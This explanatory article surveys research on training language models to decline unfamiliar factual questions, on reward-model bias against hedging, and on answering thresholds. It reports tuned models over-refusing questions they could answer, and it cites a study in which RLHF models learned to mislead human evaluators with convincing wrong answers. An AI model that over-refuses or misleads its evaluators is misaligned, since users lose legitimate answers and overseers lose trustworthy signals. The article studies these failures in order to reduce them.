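| Training targets | Replies to familiar test questions | Replies as questions become less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| True answers throughout | Mostly right | More and more wrong answers |
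| "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions, true answers on the rest | Mostly right | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" targets, placed at random | A mix of answers and "I don't know" | "I don't know" about as often as before |

Two of these models were trained on the same number of "I don't know" examples, but only the one that saw them on unfamiliar questions learned when to use the phrase. The other saw them on random questions and declined at about the same rate however familiar the question was. Kang and colleagues got similar results with another small model, Mistral 7B, and found the same fallback in reinforcement learning and in reward models.

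The blind guess also helps explain why only one of the three models in Becker and colleagues' biography experiment declined often. That model's ordinary training answers kept to known facts, so nearly all of its training examples on unfamiliar material were refusals. For the other two models, the best blind guess was a mixture of refusing and inventing.

Kang and colleagues point out that their account describes wholly unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions, like the one about the bridge, are partly familiar. Their test questions also came from the same source as the training questions, so the experiments don't show that a model will recognise an unfamiliar question on a new subject.

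### Variants from R-Tuning to Llama 3

The name "refusal-aware" comes from *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), which used a version of the recipe that needs little compute. The model answered each training question once, and its answer was compared with the reference. In the paper's main version, the training target contains the reference answer even if the model got the question wrong. A follow-up then asks whether the model is sure, and the target continues with "I am sure" if the model's answer matched the reference or "I am unsure" if it didn't. This teaches the model to hedge rather than decline, because the reply still contains an answer.

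Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with one of 16 stock phrases, to teach the model to abstain. Some of the phrases, such as "It is impossible to know", claim more than the model's ignorance justifies. When asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, one tuned model replied that it was impossible to know. This avoided naming the wrong city, but it was false, since the reference answer is Paris.

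In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of labelling the same 8,000 TriviaQA questions, using ten samples per question and a cut-off of 0.1. They tuned Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had already trained as a chatbot. Their "Absolute" method is the basic recipe. Two "Confidence" methods add a statement of confidence before each answer they keep, either as a number ("I'm only about 40% confident") or in words ("I'm not completely sure about this, but"). "Multisample" turns all ten samples into training examples, replacing each wrong answer with "I don't know". The bridge question would appear ten times, four times with the date and six times with "I don't know".

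SFT on these ten examples pushes the probability of declining the bridge question towards 60%. Yang and colleagues tested each model on its most likely reply rather than a random sample, so Multisample probably works like a cut-off of about one half. That would explain why it makes models more cautious than Absolute does.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, used a far stricter cut-off. They counted a question as known only if Llama 2 7B Chat answered it correctly ten times out of ten. For all other questions, the target response was the same sentence, stating that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. They trained on about 79,000 TriviaQA questions and scored each answer by checking whether it contained the reference text. This check agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA, so some of the "unknown" labels are probably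 grading errors.

The table separates results for known and unknown questions. The rates for R-Tuning are calculated from the answer rates and accuracies that Zhang and colleagues published for ParaRel, a set of questions about facts such as citizenship and place of birth.

| Method | Model | Test questions | Unknown questions declined | Known questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning with replaced answers (Zhang and colleagues) | LLaMA 13B | ParaRel | 84% | 17% |
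| Absolute (Yang and colleagues) | Llama 2 13B Chat | TriviaQA | 48% | 10% |
| Confidence in words (Yang and colleagues) | Llama 2 13B Chat | TriviaQA | 59% | 11% |
| Multisample (Yang and colleagues) | Llama 2 13B Chat | TriviaQA | 68% | 16% |
| SFT with a cut-off of 1.0 (Cheng and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B Chat | TriviaQA | 84% | 43% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. In the first four, a question counts as known if the model answered it correctly in a single attempt before the training, while Cheng and colleagues required ten correct answers out of ten. Yang and colleagues also exclude from the unknown group any question that the tuned model answered correctly. Within their experiment, where the definitions are constant, stating confidence in words raised the refusal rate on unknown questions 11 points above that of Absolute and barely increased over-refusal. More detailed information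 about how well the model knows each fact therefore seems to help.

Training also worked better than prompting. When Yang and colleagues only told the 13B model in the prompt that it could decline, it declined 34% of unknown questions and 12.5% of known ones. With the same prompt, the 7B model declined 62% and 37%. After it was trained to express its confidence in words, the 7B model declined 56% of unknown questions and only 11% of known ones. The training had little effect on other tasks such as summarizing and creative writing, where GPT-4 rated the 13B model's replies 8.62 out of 10 before training and 8.61 after.

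*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its next generation of models, describes a version of the recipe that the company used in a released chatbot. The method, called knowledge probing, started from pretraining text instead of a quiz. Llama 3 wrote a factual question about a snippet of that text and answered it several times. It then checked its answers against the snippet and separately rated whether they were informative. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal as the training target. Requiring consistent errors amounts to a low cut-off, which should limit over-refusal.

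These experiments used models that are now several generations old, but researchers still use the method. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning to models that read retrieved documents before they answer. Such models can draw on the documents as well as their memory, so the study also tests a version that includes documents in the training prompts and trains the model to refuse if it can't answer even with their help. The biography experiment by Becker and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to long answers by checking single claims within them.

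### Over-refusal and the cut-off

Cheng and colleagues counted a question as known if the original model answered it correctly ten times out of ten, which was true of 45 in every 100 TriviaQA test questions. Of every 100 questions, their tuned model answered about 29 correctly and 6 wrongly. It declined 46 unknown questions, as intended, but also 19 known ones, which is more than two in five of the known questions.

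The strict cut-off is probably part of the reason. It puts "I don't know" on questions that the model nearly always gets right, so the model is trained to decline some questions and answer others that it can barely distinguish from them. Ten samples are also a rough measure. If a model gets a question right 95% of the time, there is a 40% chance of at least one wrong answer in ten, which is enough for an "I don't know" label with a cut-off of 1.0. With a cut-off of 0.1, a question that the model gets right only 5% of the time has a 40% chance of counting as known, because one right answer in ten is enough.

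Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both varied the cut-off and found that raising it made models decline more questions of both kinds. Cheng and colleagues recommend a high cut-off because it raised their "truthful rate", the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or rightly declines. Part of that rise comes from the measure itself, because a higher cut-off classes more questions as unknown and the model gets credit for declining them. With a cut-off of 1.0, a model that declined everything would have a truthful rate of 55%, compared with 75% for the tuned model.

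A developer who doesn't want to settle on one cut-off can train on several. Cheng and colleagues labelled their questions using ten different cut-offs, combined the resulting datasets, and put a confidence level before each question to indicate which cut-off applied. They also added a dataset in which every target was a refusal. Users could then make the tuned model more or less cautious by changing the confidence level in the prompt. At each level, its truthful rate was at least as high as that of a model trained for that cut-off alone.

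They also tried to reduce over-refusal with preference data. For known questions, the model's own right answer was preferred to "I don't know". For unknown questions, "I don't know" was preferred to a wrong answer. After SFT on half of the questions, they trained the model directly on these pairs. It then answered 39% of all test questions correctly, up from 29% with SFT alone. But it also declined fewer of the unknown questions, 70% instead of 84%, so the gain came partly from making the model less cautious overall.

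When training stops also affects how often a model declines questions it could answer. When Cheng and colleagues tuned the 70B version of Llama 2 Chat, the copy saved when loss on held-out data was lowest tended to decline many such questions, so they used the copy from the end of training instead. Developers often choose the copy with the lowest held-out loss, which here would have made over-refusal worse.

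### Labels that go stale

The labels record which questions the model could answer before training, but training changes which ones it can answer. Like Li and colleagues, Yang and colleagues saw models become able to answer some questions and unable to answer others. They left these changes out of their caution scores and tracked overall accuracy instead.

The R-Tuning results suggest that the effect can be large. LLaMA 13B answered 41.5% of the ParaRel test questions correctly before tuning and 66.5% after ordinary SFT on true answers to similar questions, so at least a quarter of the test questions went from wrong to right. Some of this gain may reflect better guessing, for instance about a person's native language from their name, but labels made before tuning would mark all of these questions as unknown.

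The version of R-Tuning with replaced answers used labels of this kind. The resulting model answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right.

| LLaMA 13B on ParaRel | Ordinary SFT | R-Tuning with replaced answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 66.5% | 38.3% |
| Wrong | 33.5% | 5.7% |
| Declined | 0% | 56.0% |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | 33.1 | 32.6 |

The net scores are almost equal, so the training was worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. The 17% over-refusal rate in the earlier comparison leaves out most of the lost right answers, because it covers only questions that the model could answer before any tuning.

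Another problem with the main version of R-Tuning is that, for an unknown question, it trains the model on both the right answer and "I am unsure" in the same example. If the model learns the fact, the expression of doubt is no longer accurate. This mismatch was probably small for Zhang and colleagues, because they went through the data only once and models learn unknown facts slowly. It would grow with longer training, which Kaplan and colleagues found can teach a model nearly all the new facts in its training set.

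Developers can limit the problem by first tuning the model briefly on known facts, so that it learns the format, and then sampling its answers to make the labels. They could also repeat the sampling between rounds of training, although each repeat takes another ten answers per question.

### Transfer to new subjects

A chatbot can't train on every subject users ask about, so learned caution is much more useful if it carries over to new subjects. Zhang and colleagues trained on 15 kinds of fact from ParaRel and tested on 16 others. Yang and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and tested on questions people had typed into Google, as did Cheng and colleagues.

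| Method | Unknown questions declined: training source → new questions | Known questions declined: training source → new questions |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning with replaced answers, LLaMA 13B | 84% → 86% | 17% → 40% |
| Absolute | 48% → 31% | 10% → 10% |
| Confidence in words | 59% → 51% | 11% → 14% |
| Multisample | 68% → 65% | 16% → 24% |
| SFT with a cut-off of 1.0 | 84% → 72% | Not reported |

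Every method still had an effect on the new questions, but each worked less well. With Absolute, the model went back to guessing on many unknown questions. With R-Tuning and Multisample, it stayed about as cautious on unknown questions but over-refused more. The published figures for the two smaller models that Zhang and colleagues tuned imply the same pattern, with over-refusal rising from 12% to 37% in one and from 16% to 49% in the other.

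Zhang and colleagues were more optimistic, calling refusal a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task. They relied mainly on average precision, a score that is high when a model's confident answers are right more often than its doubtful ones. On new subjects, the main version of R-Tuning beat ordinary SFT on this measure in four of six comparisons. On ParaRel, it scored 77.3 against SFT's 64.1 with LLaMA 13B, but 74.6 against 78.1 with LLaMA 7B. Training on five datasets together gave more consistent gains, including on a sixth dataset that the models hadn't trained on, so greater variety in the training questions may improve transfer.

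Some of the most impressive transfer results come from questions that nobody could answer, such as one about the lifespan of the "Leogoteo", an animal that doesn't exist. The main version of R-Tuning declined between 87% and 99% of the questions in three such sets, while LLaMA 13B after ordinary SFT declined between 2% and 12%. The SFT model from Cheng and colleagues declined 98% of questions about invented entities. But these sets contain no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. They are also relatively easy, since Llama 2 7B Chat declined 92% of the questions about invented entities when the prompt merely allowed it to.

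Yang and colleagues wrote a harder test of 1,000 questions, each asking who wrote a particular scientific paper from 2023, after the model's knowledge ended. The titles were real and gave no hint of the date. The model trained with Absolute declined only 34% of these questions, while the models trained with numerical confidence and Multisample declined 87% and 86%. These two models weren't declining everything, since they declined only 5% and 9% of 1,000 easy questions that the original model had written and answered correctly.

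The same models almost stopped declining to answer when Yang and colleagues gave them multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The Multisample model declined about 10% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and the model trained to state its confidence in words declined 3%. Adding 284 MMLU questions to the 8,000 training examples raised the Multisample model's rate to 79%, but it then also declined 45% of the questions it could answer correctly, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 34%.

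### Mistakes that resemble knowledge

The recipe uses "I don't know" as the answer to questions the model gets wrong, whereas the account by Kang and colleagues depends on questions being unfamiliar. These differ because a model can also be wrong about a subject it knows well. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model has a strong and well-founded association between Obama and Chicago, but Chicago is not where he was born. If the model says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it has no such association between her and the city.

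To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 factual prompts, of which it completed 3,506 correctly. They then blocked information from the subject's name from reaching the rest of the computation and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They attributed an error to an association with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. By this test, 1,406 errors came from such an association, while the other 7,381 depended much less on the subject.

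The researchers then trained models to decline questions where they had made one kind of error or the other, while still answering the questions they got right. Models trained on errors without a strong association refused 82% of the time on errors of that kind. The rate was only 33% for models trained on errors like "Chicago". Inside the model, these errors look much like correct recall, so the training had little basis for telling the two apart. More "I don't know" labels might raise the rate, but the models would probably also decline more questions they could answer correctly.

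Errors based on an association are more common on popular subjects. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 1% of the model's answers were errors of this kind, and 94% were errors without an association. Among the most viewed subjects, the figures were 14% and 34%. Nearly three in ten errors about the most viewed subjects were therefore the kind that "I don't know" training seldom prevented.

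## What raters and reward models prize: hedging or confidence

A developer has to find out what the model knows before writing a good "I don't know" demonstration. Preference feedback seems to require less work, because raters only have to say which finished answer is better. Whether it makes the chatbot more cautious about facts depends on how raters respond to expressions of doubt, and the evidence on that is mixed.

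### How InstructGPT came to hedge

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes told users that a simple question had no single answer and listed several possibilities, even when one was fairly clearly right. Their example was the question of what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 replied that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in, because pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT began, "There is no way to accurately predict what will happen". It then listed unpredictable factors, such as the cannonball's weight and the pumpkin's material, before offering possible outcomes that ranged from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to obliterating it. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably just explode.

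They suspected that their own instructions were partly to blame, because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, or admitting the limits of what one knows. Labelers may therefore have ranked hedged answers higher, which would have taught the reward model to score hedging highly. The guess is plausible, but they picked the pumpkin example by hand, didn't count how often such answers occurred, and didn't train a comparison model without the instruction.

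On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, RLHF models tended to give true but uninformative replies when the prompt told them to say "I have no comment" if they weren't certain. GPT-3 was worse at this and more likely to state a falsehood confidently. Without that instruction, the largest RLHF model gave almost no evasive replies. RLHF had made the model more likely to decline when the prompt told it to, which might reflect better instruction-following more than humility.

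Hedging didn't make InstructGPT's answers reliable, either. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer. It said some experts believed that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, though no hard scientific evidence supported these theories. The reply sounds cautious, but it accepts an absurd premise and invents experts.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

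RLHF amplifies small differences in reward, and hedging is no exception. Suppose labelers compare pairs of answers that differ only in whether they hedge, and choose the hedged one 60% of the time. The preference formula then gives a reward gap of

$$r_{\text{hedged}}-r_{\text{direct}}=\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40}=\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$$

With a drift penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the chatbot that maximises the RLHF objective exactly has higher odds of hedging than the SFT model it started from, by a factor of

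$$e^{0.405/0.1}=1.5^{10}\approx 58$$

If the SFT model hedged in 5% of its answers, its odds of hedging were 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 58 gives about 3 to 1, so the tuned chatbot hedges in about 75% of its answers. When raters slightly dislike hedging, the same arithmetic lowers the odds.

| Pairs in which raters choose the hedged answer | Reward gap | Odds of hedging at β = 0.1 | A 5% habit becomes |
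|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | Divided by 58 | 0.1% |
| 47% | −0.12 | Divided by 3.3 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 0 | Unchanged | 5% |
| 55% | 0.20 | Multiplied by 7.4 | 28% |
| 60% | 0.41 | Multiplied by 58 | 75% |

If raters like hedging equally on all questions, RLHF multiplies the odds of hedging by 58 whether or not the model can answer correctly. Suppose the SFT model hedged on 2% of the questions it could answer and 20% of those it couldn't. After RLHF, it would hedge on 54% and 94%. The chatbot would still hedge more often on questions it couldn't answer, but users would learn much less from a hedge than before, because it would also hedge on more than half of the questions it could answer.

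Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so these figures show only the direction and potential size of the effect. However, InstructGPT's drift penalty was weaker than the one assumed here.

### Evidence that raters favour confidence

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied four public datasets of rater preferences, including ones from OpenAI and from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They counted phrases that express doubt, such as "I think it's", and certainty, such as "I'm sure it's". Doubt appeared in 4.47% of the answers that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Certainty was also slightly rarer in chosen answers, at 2.72% against 2.95%. In pairwise comparisons, raters chose answers with doubt 9% less often than plain answers and 8% less often than answers with certainty. Zhou and colleagues concluded that raters do not especially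 favor certainty but do penalize doubt.

This bias is small, and wording may not explain all of it. The two answers in a pair also differ in content, and a writer or model that hedges often knows less, so some hedged answers may have lost because their content was worse.

The researchers then tested a reward model trained on these datasets, from the open-source project OpenAssistant. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed only by the opening words of a reply, so that no fact could influence the score. Plain openings such as "The answer is" scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the preference formula, the gap between plain and doubtful wording implies that raters would choose the plain version more than 99% of the time, but the data showed only a slight bias. The reward model seems to have learned a stronger bias than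 the raters had, though the gap may also reflect the fact that it normally scores complete replies.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models before and after RLHF. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the SFT model expressed doubt more often than certainty, while text-davinci-003, tuned with RLHF, did the opposite. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions, although the chat versions had undergone both SFT and RLHF. This fits poorly with the pumpkin example, because text-davinci-003 and InstructGPT came from the same company and were tuned in a similar way.

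Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran a more controlled test of human judgement in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to be either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of the answers from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third scored assertiveness. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. This could mean that people rate answers higher for being assertive or, as the researchers acknowledge, that good answers seem more assertive.

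The error markings are harder to explain away. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. The cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, mainly because they were shorter and claimed less, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more.

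In an earlier part of the study, the researchers estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered an answer's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and far more than factual errors did. These refusals were of tasks a model can always attempt, such as writing a product description, so they were less excusable than an honest "I don't know" about an obscure date. Still, a reward model trained on such scores could learn to rate a fluent falsehood above an abstention.

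### The same bias in current reward models

Reward models have improved a great deal since the one Zhou and colleagues tested, but the bias against doubt has persisted. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models used in RLHF favour answers that state high confidence, regardless of their quality. It also found that RLHF leads chatbots to express too much confidence in their responses.

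Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. They took questions with known answers from four collections and worded each candidate answer in two ways: "The answer is…" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". They argue that a good reward model should order the four combinations like this:

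$$r(\text{right, direct})\ \ge\ r(\text{right, hedged})\ \ge\ r(\text{wrong, hedged})\ \ge\ r(\text{wrong, direct})$$

The first and last comparisons reward the model for sounding confident when it is right and hedging when it is wrong, and the middle one puts correctness above style. All five reward models broke this pattern. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, they picked the right answer less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average.

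The most striking result came from Skywork-Llama-8B, then the top scorer on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark for reward models. On multiple-choice arithmetic problems, it scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one in only 26.5% of cases. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in 0.7% of cases. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged right one.

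The bias varies between reward models and subjects. The smallest drop, 9.4 points, came from the OpenAssistant reward model, which had given low scores to openings that expressed doubt. It penalizes doubt less when the reply also contains an answer. On PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI correctly scored hedged wrong answers above direct ones 62.6% of the time.

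### Repairing the reward model

Fein and colleagues removed much of the bias without retraining. A reward model turns each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal activity, and computes the score from that. The researchers recorded this activity for hundreds of answers in both wordings and subtracted the average for direct answers from the average for hedged ones. The result is a direction $p$, scaled to length 1, that captures how hedging changes the activity. They then removed that direction from the activity $h$ of every new answer before computing the score:

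$$h_{\text{new}} = h-(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The figures below show how often Skywork-Llama-8B gave the first answer in each comparison a higher score, before and after the repair.

| Comparison | Arithmetic | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and hedged over wrong and direct | 26.5% → 68.1% | 46.3% → 73.0% | 66.8% → 81.1% | 43.0% → 66.5% |
| Wrong and hedged over wrong and direct | 0.7% → 60.2% | 2.4% → 47.1% | 8.3% → 76.0% | 10.0% → 55.7% |
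| Right and direct over right and hedged, on questions the reward model gets right | 100% → 59.9% | 99.7% → 65.4% | 98.8% → 74.3% | 93.1% → 58.6% |
| Right and direct over right and hedged, on questions it gets wrong | 100% → 50.8% | 98.6% → 33.7% | 87.2% → 23.1% | 91.4% → 47.3% |

The third row shows a drawback of the repair. Before it, the reward model always scored a direct right answer above a hedged one on the arithmetic problems it could judge correctly. Afterwards it did so only 59.9% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, it gives a higher score for doubting an answer that it rates as right, so a chatbot trained on these scores might learn some needless hedging in place of false confidence.

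The last two rows suggest that the bias had obscured useful information. On PlausibleQA, the repaired reward model scores the direct wording higher in 74.3% of cases when it can identify the right answer, but in only 23.1% when it can't, which is roughly what calibrated feedback would look like. On arithmetic the figures are 59.9% and 50.8%, so even after the repair, its scores do little to distinguish the two situations.

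Average accuracy on RewardBench2, the usual benchmark, was 70.1% both before and after the repair, so a developer who looked only at that number would have missed both the original bias and the drawbacks of removing it.

A similar repair can also make a reward model worse. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the highest-scoring label matched the reward model's accuracy. Removing the direction for confidence raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because the direction reflected accuracy as well as bias. Removing it at half strength left the original correlation intact.

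Leng and colleagues changed the training instead, using two methods. One adds explicit confidence scores to the reward model's training data so that it learns to link stated confidence to quality. The other leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts each reward during RLHF by comparing it with a running average of earlier rewards. Both methods reduced calibration error and kept performance close to that of standard RLHF.

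### When fixing one bias creates another

Fein and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on the reward model they had repaired for hedging, and a related study gives reason to be cautious about what would happen if they did. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned a small Llama chatbot using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. In some runs, they subtracted a penalty for every token to discourage long answers. The answers became shorter, but the chatbot also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice MMLU exam stayed the same, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage.

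Length and confidence are linked in ordinary text, partly because caveats take up words. Once the penalty blocked one way of raising the score, training raised it in another way. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published attempts to remove biases from preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift of this kind. The researchers recommend measuring confidence, length and flattery, along with correctness, in the trained chatbot's own answers.

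In the runs without a length penalty, the chatbot's stated confidence stayed at its starting level, even though the same reward model had scored hedged answers poorly. A biased reward model therefore doesn't always make a chatbot more confident. This may be because the chatbot had already gone through a full round of tuning before the experiment and seldom hedged to begin with, so RLHF had little hedging to remove.

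### Why raters can't supply the missing signal

A rater who knew every fact would probably choose the direct version of a right answer and the hedged version of a wrong one, which is the ordering Fein and colleagues recommend. Over many comparisons, the chatbot would then get more reward for expressing doubt where it tends to be wrong. But real raters often can't tell which answer is right. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, agreement between raters was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal, which is easy to see, but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

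Raters' general impression of an answer can affect how factual they judge it to be. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy independently of the prompt. A hesitant tone may likewise make an answer seem less true.

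Preference data may also be scarce on obscure subjects, where a chatbot most needs to learn to hold back. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labelers to skip items that required expertise they lacked. That was sensible, since random choices would only add noise, but it left out many of those subjects.

When raters judge by how convincing an answer is, training makes answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report that an ordinary, imperfect reward leads models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the answers are wrong. To test whether the reward was responsible, they also trained models with a perfect one, which rewarded only correct answers on a question-answering task and only programs that passed every test on a programming task. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only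 slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations accompanying the answers were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often chose the "unsure" label. Because the evaluators couldn't see the improvement, RLHF based on their approval would have rewarded it little.

Even accurate rankings record only which answer is better, not by how much. A labeler might put a right answer first, "I don't know" second and a wrong answer third. Scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 fit this ranking, as do 1, 0.1 and 0, but the first set would teach a chatbot to decline unless it was nearly certain, and the second would teach it to guess at almost everything. The reward model can infer the size of a gap only from how often raters disagree. If all raters prefer the answer without a spelling mistake in one comparison and the answer without a dangerous falsehood in another, the model can score the two gaps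 as equally large.

The size matters because RLHF acts on the scores themselves. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, two reward models can rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different chatbots. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the drift penalty. In the 60% example, doubling would square the factor of 58 and raise the rate of hedging from 5% to 99%, instead of 75%. A benchmark that checks only rankings can't detect this difference.

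### Reward models that guess, and a conservative alternative

Reward models also have gaps in their knowledge, since developers build them from language models. Kang and colleagues showed that reward models, like chatbots, fall back on a blind guess when the material is unfamiliar. They trained two reward models to score right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. In the familiar part of the training data, half of the answers were right. The unfamiliar part contained only right answers for the first model and only wrong answers for the second. As test questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards scoring every answer 1, and the second towards scoring every answer 0.

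A reward model does more harm when it scores an invented fact too high than when it scores an unfamiliar but true fact too low. Through RLHF, the first error teaches the chatbot to invent more, while the second only teaches it to leave out some true details. Kang and colleagues therefore proposed **conservative reward models**, which give low scores to claims they can't assess.

The method depends on whose answers the reward model learns from:

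1. Tune the pretrained model briefly so that it can do the task, for instance writing biographies.
2. Have it write answers to many prompts.
3. Check the answers against an outside source and compute a true score for each.
4. Train the reward model, built from the same pretrained model, on these answers and scores.

When the model that writes the training answers has the same gaps in knowledge as the reward model, its answers on subjects unfamiliar to both will mostly be made up and get low scores. The reward model therefore learns to give unfamiliar material low scores. If a better-informed model writes the answers, the reward model sees high scores on claims it can't assess, and learns to score unfamiliar claims generously. The same mismatch in knowledge makes human demonstrations risky.

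Kang and colleagues compared the two approaches using Llama 2 7B, on biographies and on plots of films and books. The standard reward model learned from answers by GPT-3.5, and the conservative one from answers by Llama 2 7B itself. To produce the true scores, an automated checker looked up each claim, adding 2 points if it was correct and subtracting 3 if it was false.

| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plots |
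|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two chatbots trained with reinforcement learning gave about the same number of true facts, so the conservative reward model helped mainly by reducing the number of false ones. It did this by training the chatbot to say less about unfamiliar subjects. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet series, the SFT model made up a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The chatbot trained with the conservative reward model said only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

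This is caution by leaving things out, without hedging or saying "I don't know". The method also relied on an automated checker with access to an outside source, which supplied information that raters don't normally provide. Using the checker directly in reinforcement learning would have been too slow and expensive, but the reward model needed far fewer checked answers. Each chatbot did only one kind of task, so the results don't show how well the method would work for a general assistant, which gets many requests with no facts to check.

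### What developers tell raters to reward

The conflicting evidence on hedging makes more sense if raters follow instructions when they have them and otherwise react to tone. The InstructGPT labelers were explicitly told to reward humility. The crowdworkers who scored quality for Hosking and colleagues used whatever criteria they thought important, and favoured assertive answers. This explanation is likely but untested, since none of these studies had two groups of raters judge the same answers, one with such an instruction and one without.

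Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness while collecting InstructGPT's training data, and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. A hedged answer can easily lose when labelers compare answers for helpfulness, which may be why InstructGPT hedged on some questions but not on most.

The kind of hedge probably matters as well. In its reply about the pumpkin, InstructGPT states flatly that nobody could predict the outcome and supports this with a list of factors that looks thorough, but it never admits that it doesn't know. Phrases like "I'm not sure, but I think" express the speaker's own doubt, and both Zhou and colleagues and Fein and colleagues found that this wording lowers scores. Raters could easily reward the first kind of hedge and mark down the second, which would teach a chatbot to present its own ignorance as a fact about the world.

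The effect of preference training on caution varies by developer. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chatbots to indicate how certain they were, six used expressions of certainty significantly more often than expressions of doubt, while Anthropic's Claude 2 was more balanced. Preference training made the OLMo 3 models much more likely to decline.

Developers now publish some of what they want from their models, and OpenAI does so mainly in its Model Spec. The February 2025 version included the guideline "Express uncertainty", according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises one of them, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated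 Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, adds that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address.

Truthfulness about uncertainty is a better target than humility because it penalizes needless doubt as well as false confidence. It is also harder to rate. A labeler can easily see whether an answer sounds humble, but to judge whether its doubt is truthful, the labeler would have to know how likely the model was to be right, and the two answers being compared don't show that.

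## How the penalty for wrong answers decides when a model declines

Raters' rankings don't show how much worse a wrong answer is than "I don't know". For questions with known answers, developers can skip the raters and set the rewards themselves. A short calculation then shows when a model does better to decline.

### The answering threshold

Let a right answer earn $r$, a wrong answer cost $w$ and an abstention earn $a$. A model with a chance $p$ of being right can expect to earn $pr-(1-p)w$ by answering. Answering beats abstaining when

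$$pr-(1-p)w>a,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{a+w}{r+w}$$

The fraction on the right is the answering threshold. Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change it. A test that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong answer therefore creates the same incentive as one that gives 1, 0.75 and 0, with a threshold of 75% in both cases.

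| Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer | Answering threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.3 | −1 | 65% |
| 1 | 0 | −10 | 91% |

The first row shows the correctness-only reward, under which a model never gains by declining. The formula assumes that the model has some estimate of $p$. If its estimates are poor, it will decline the wrong questions regardless of the reward.

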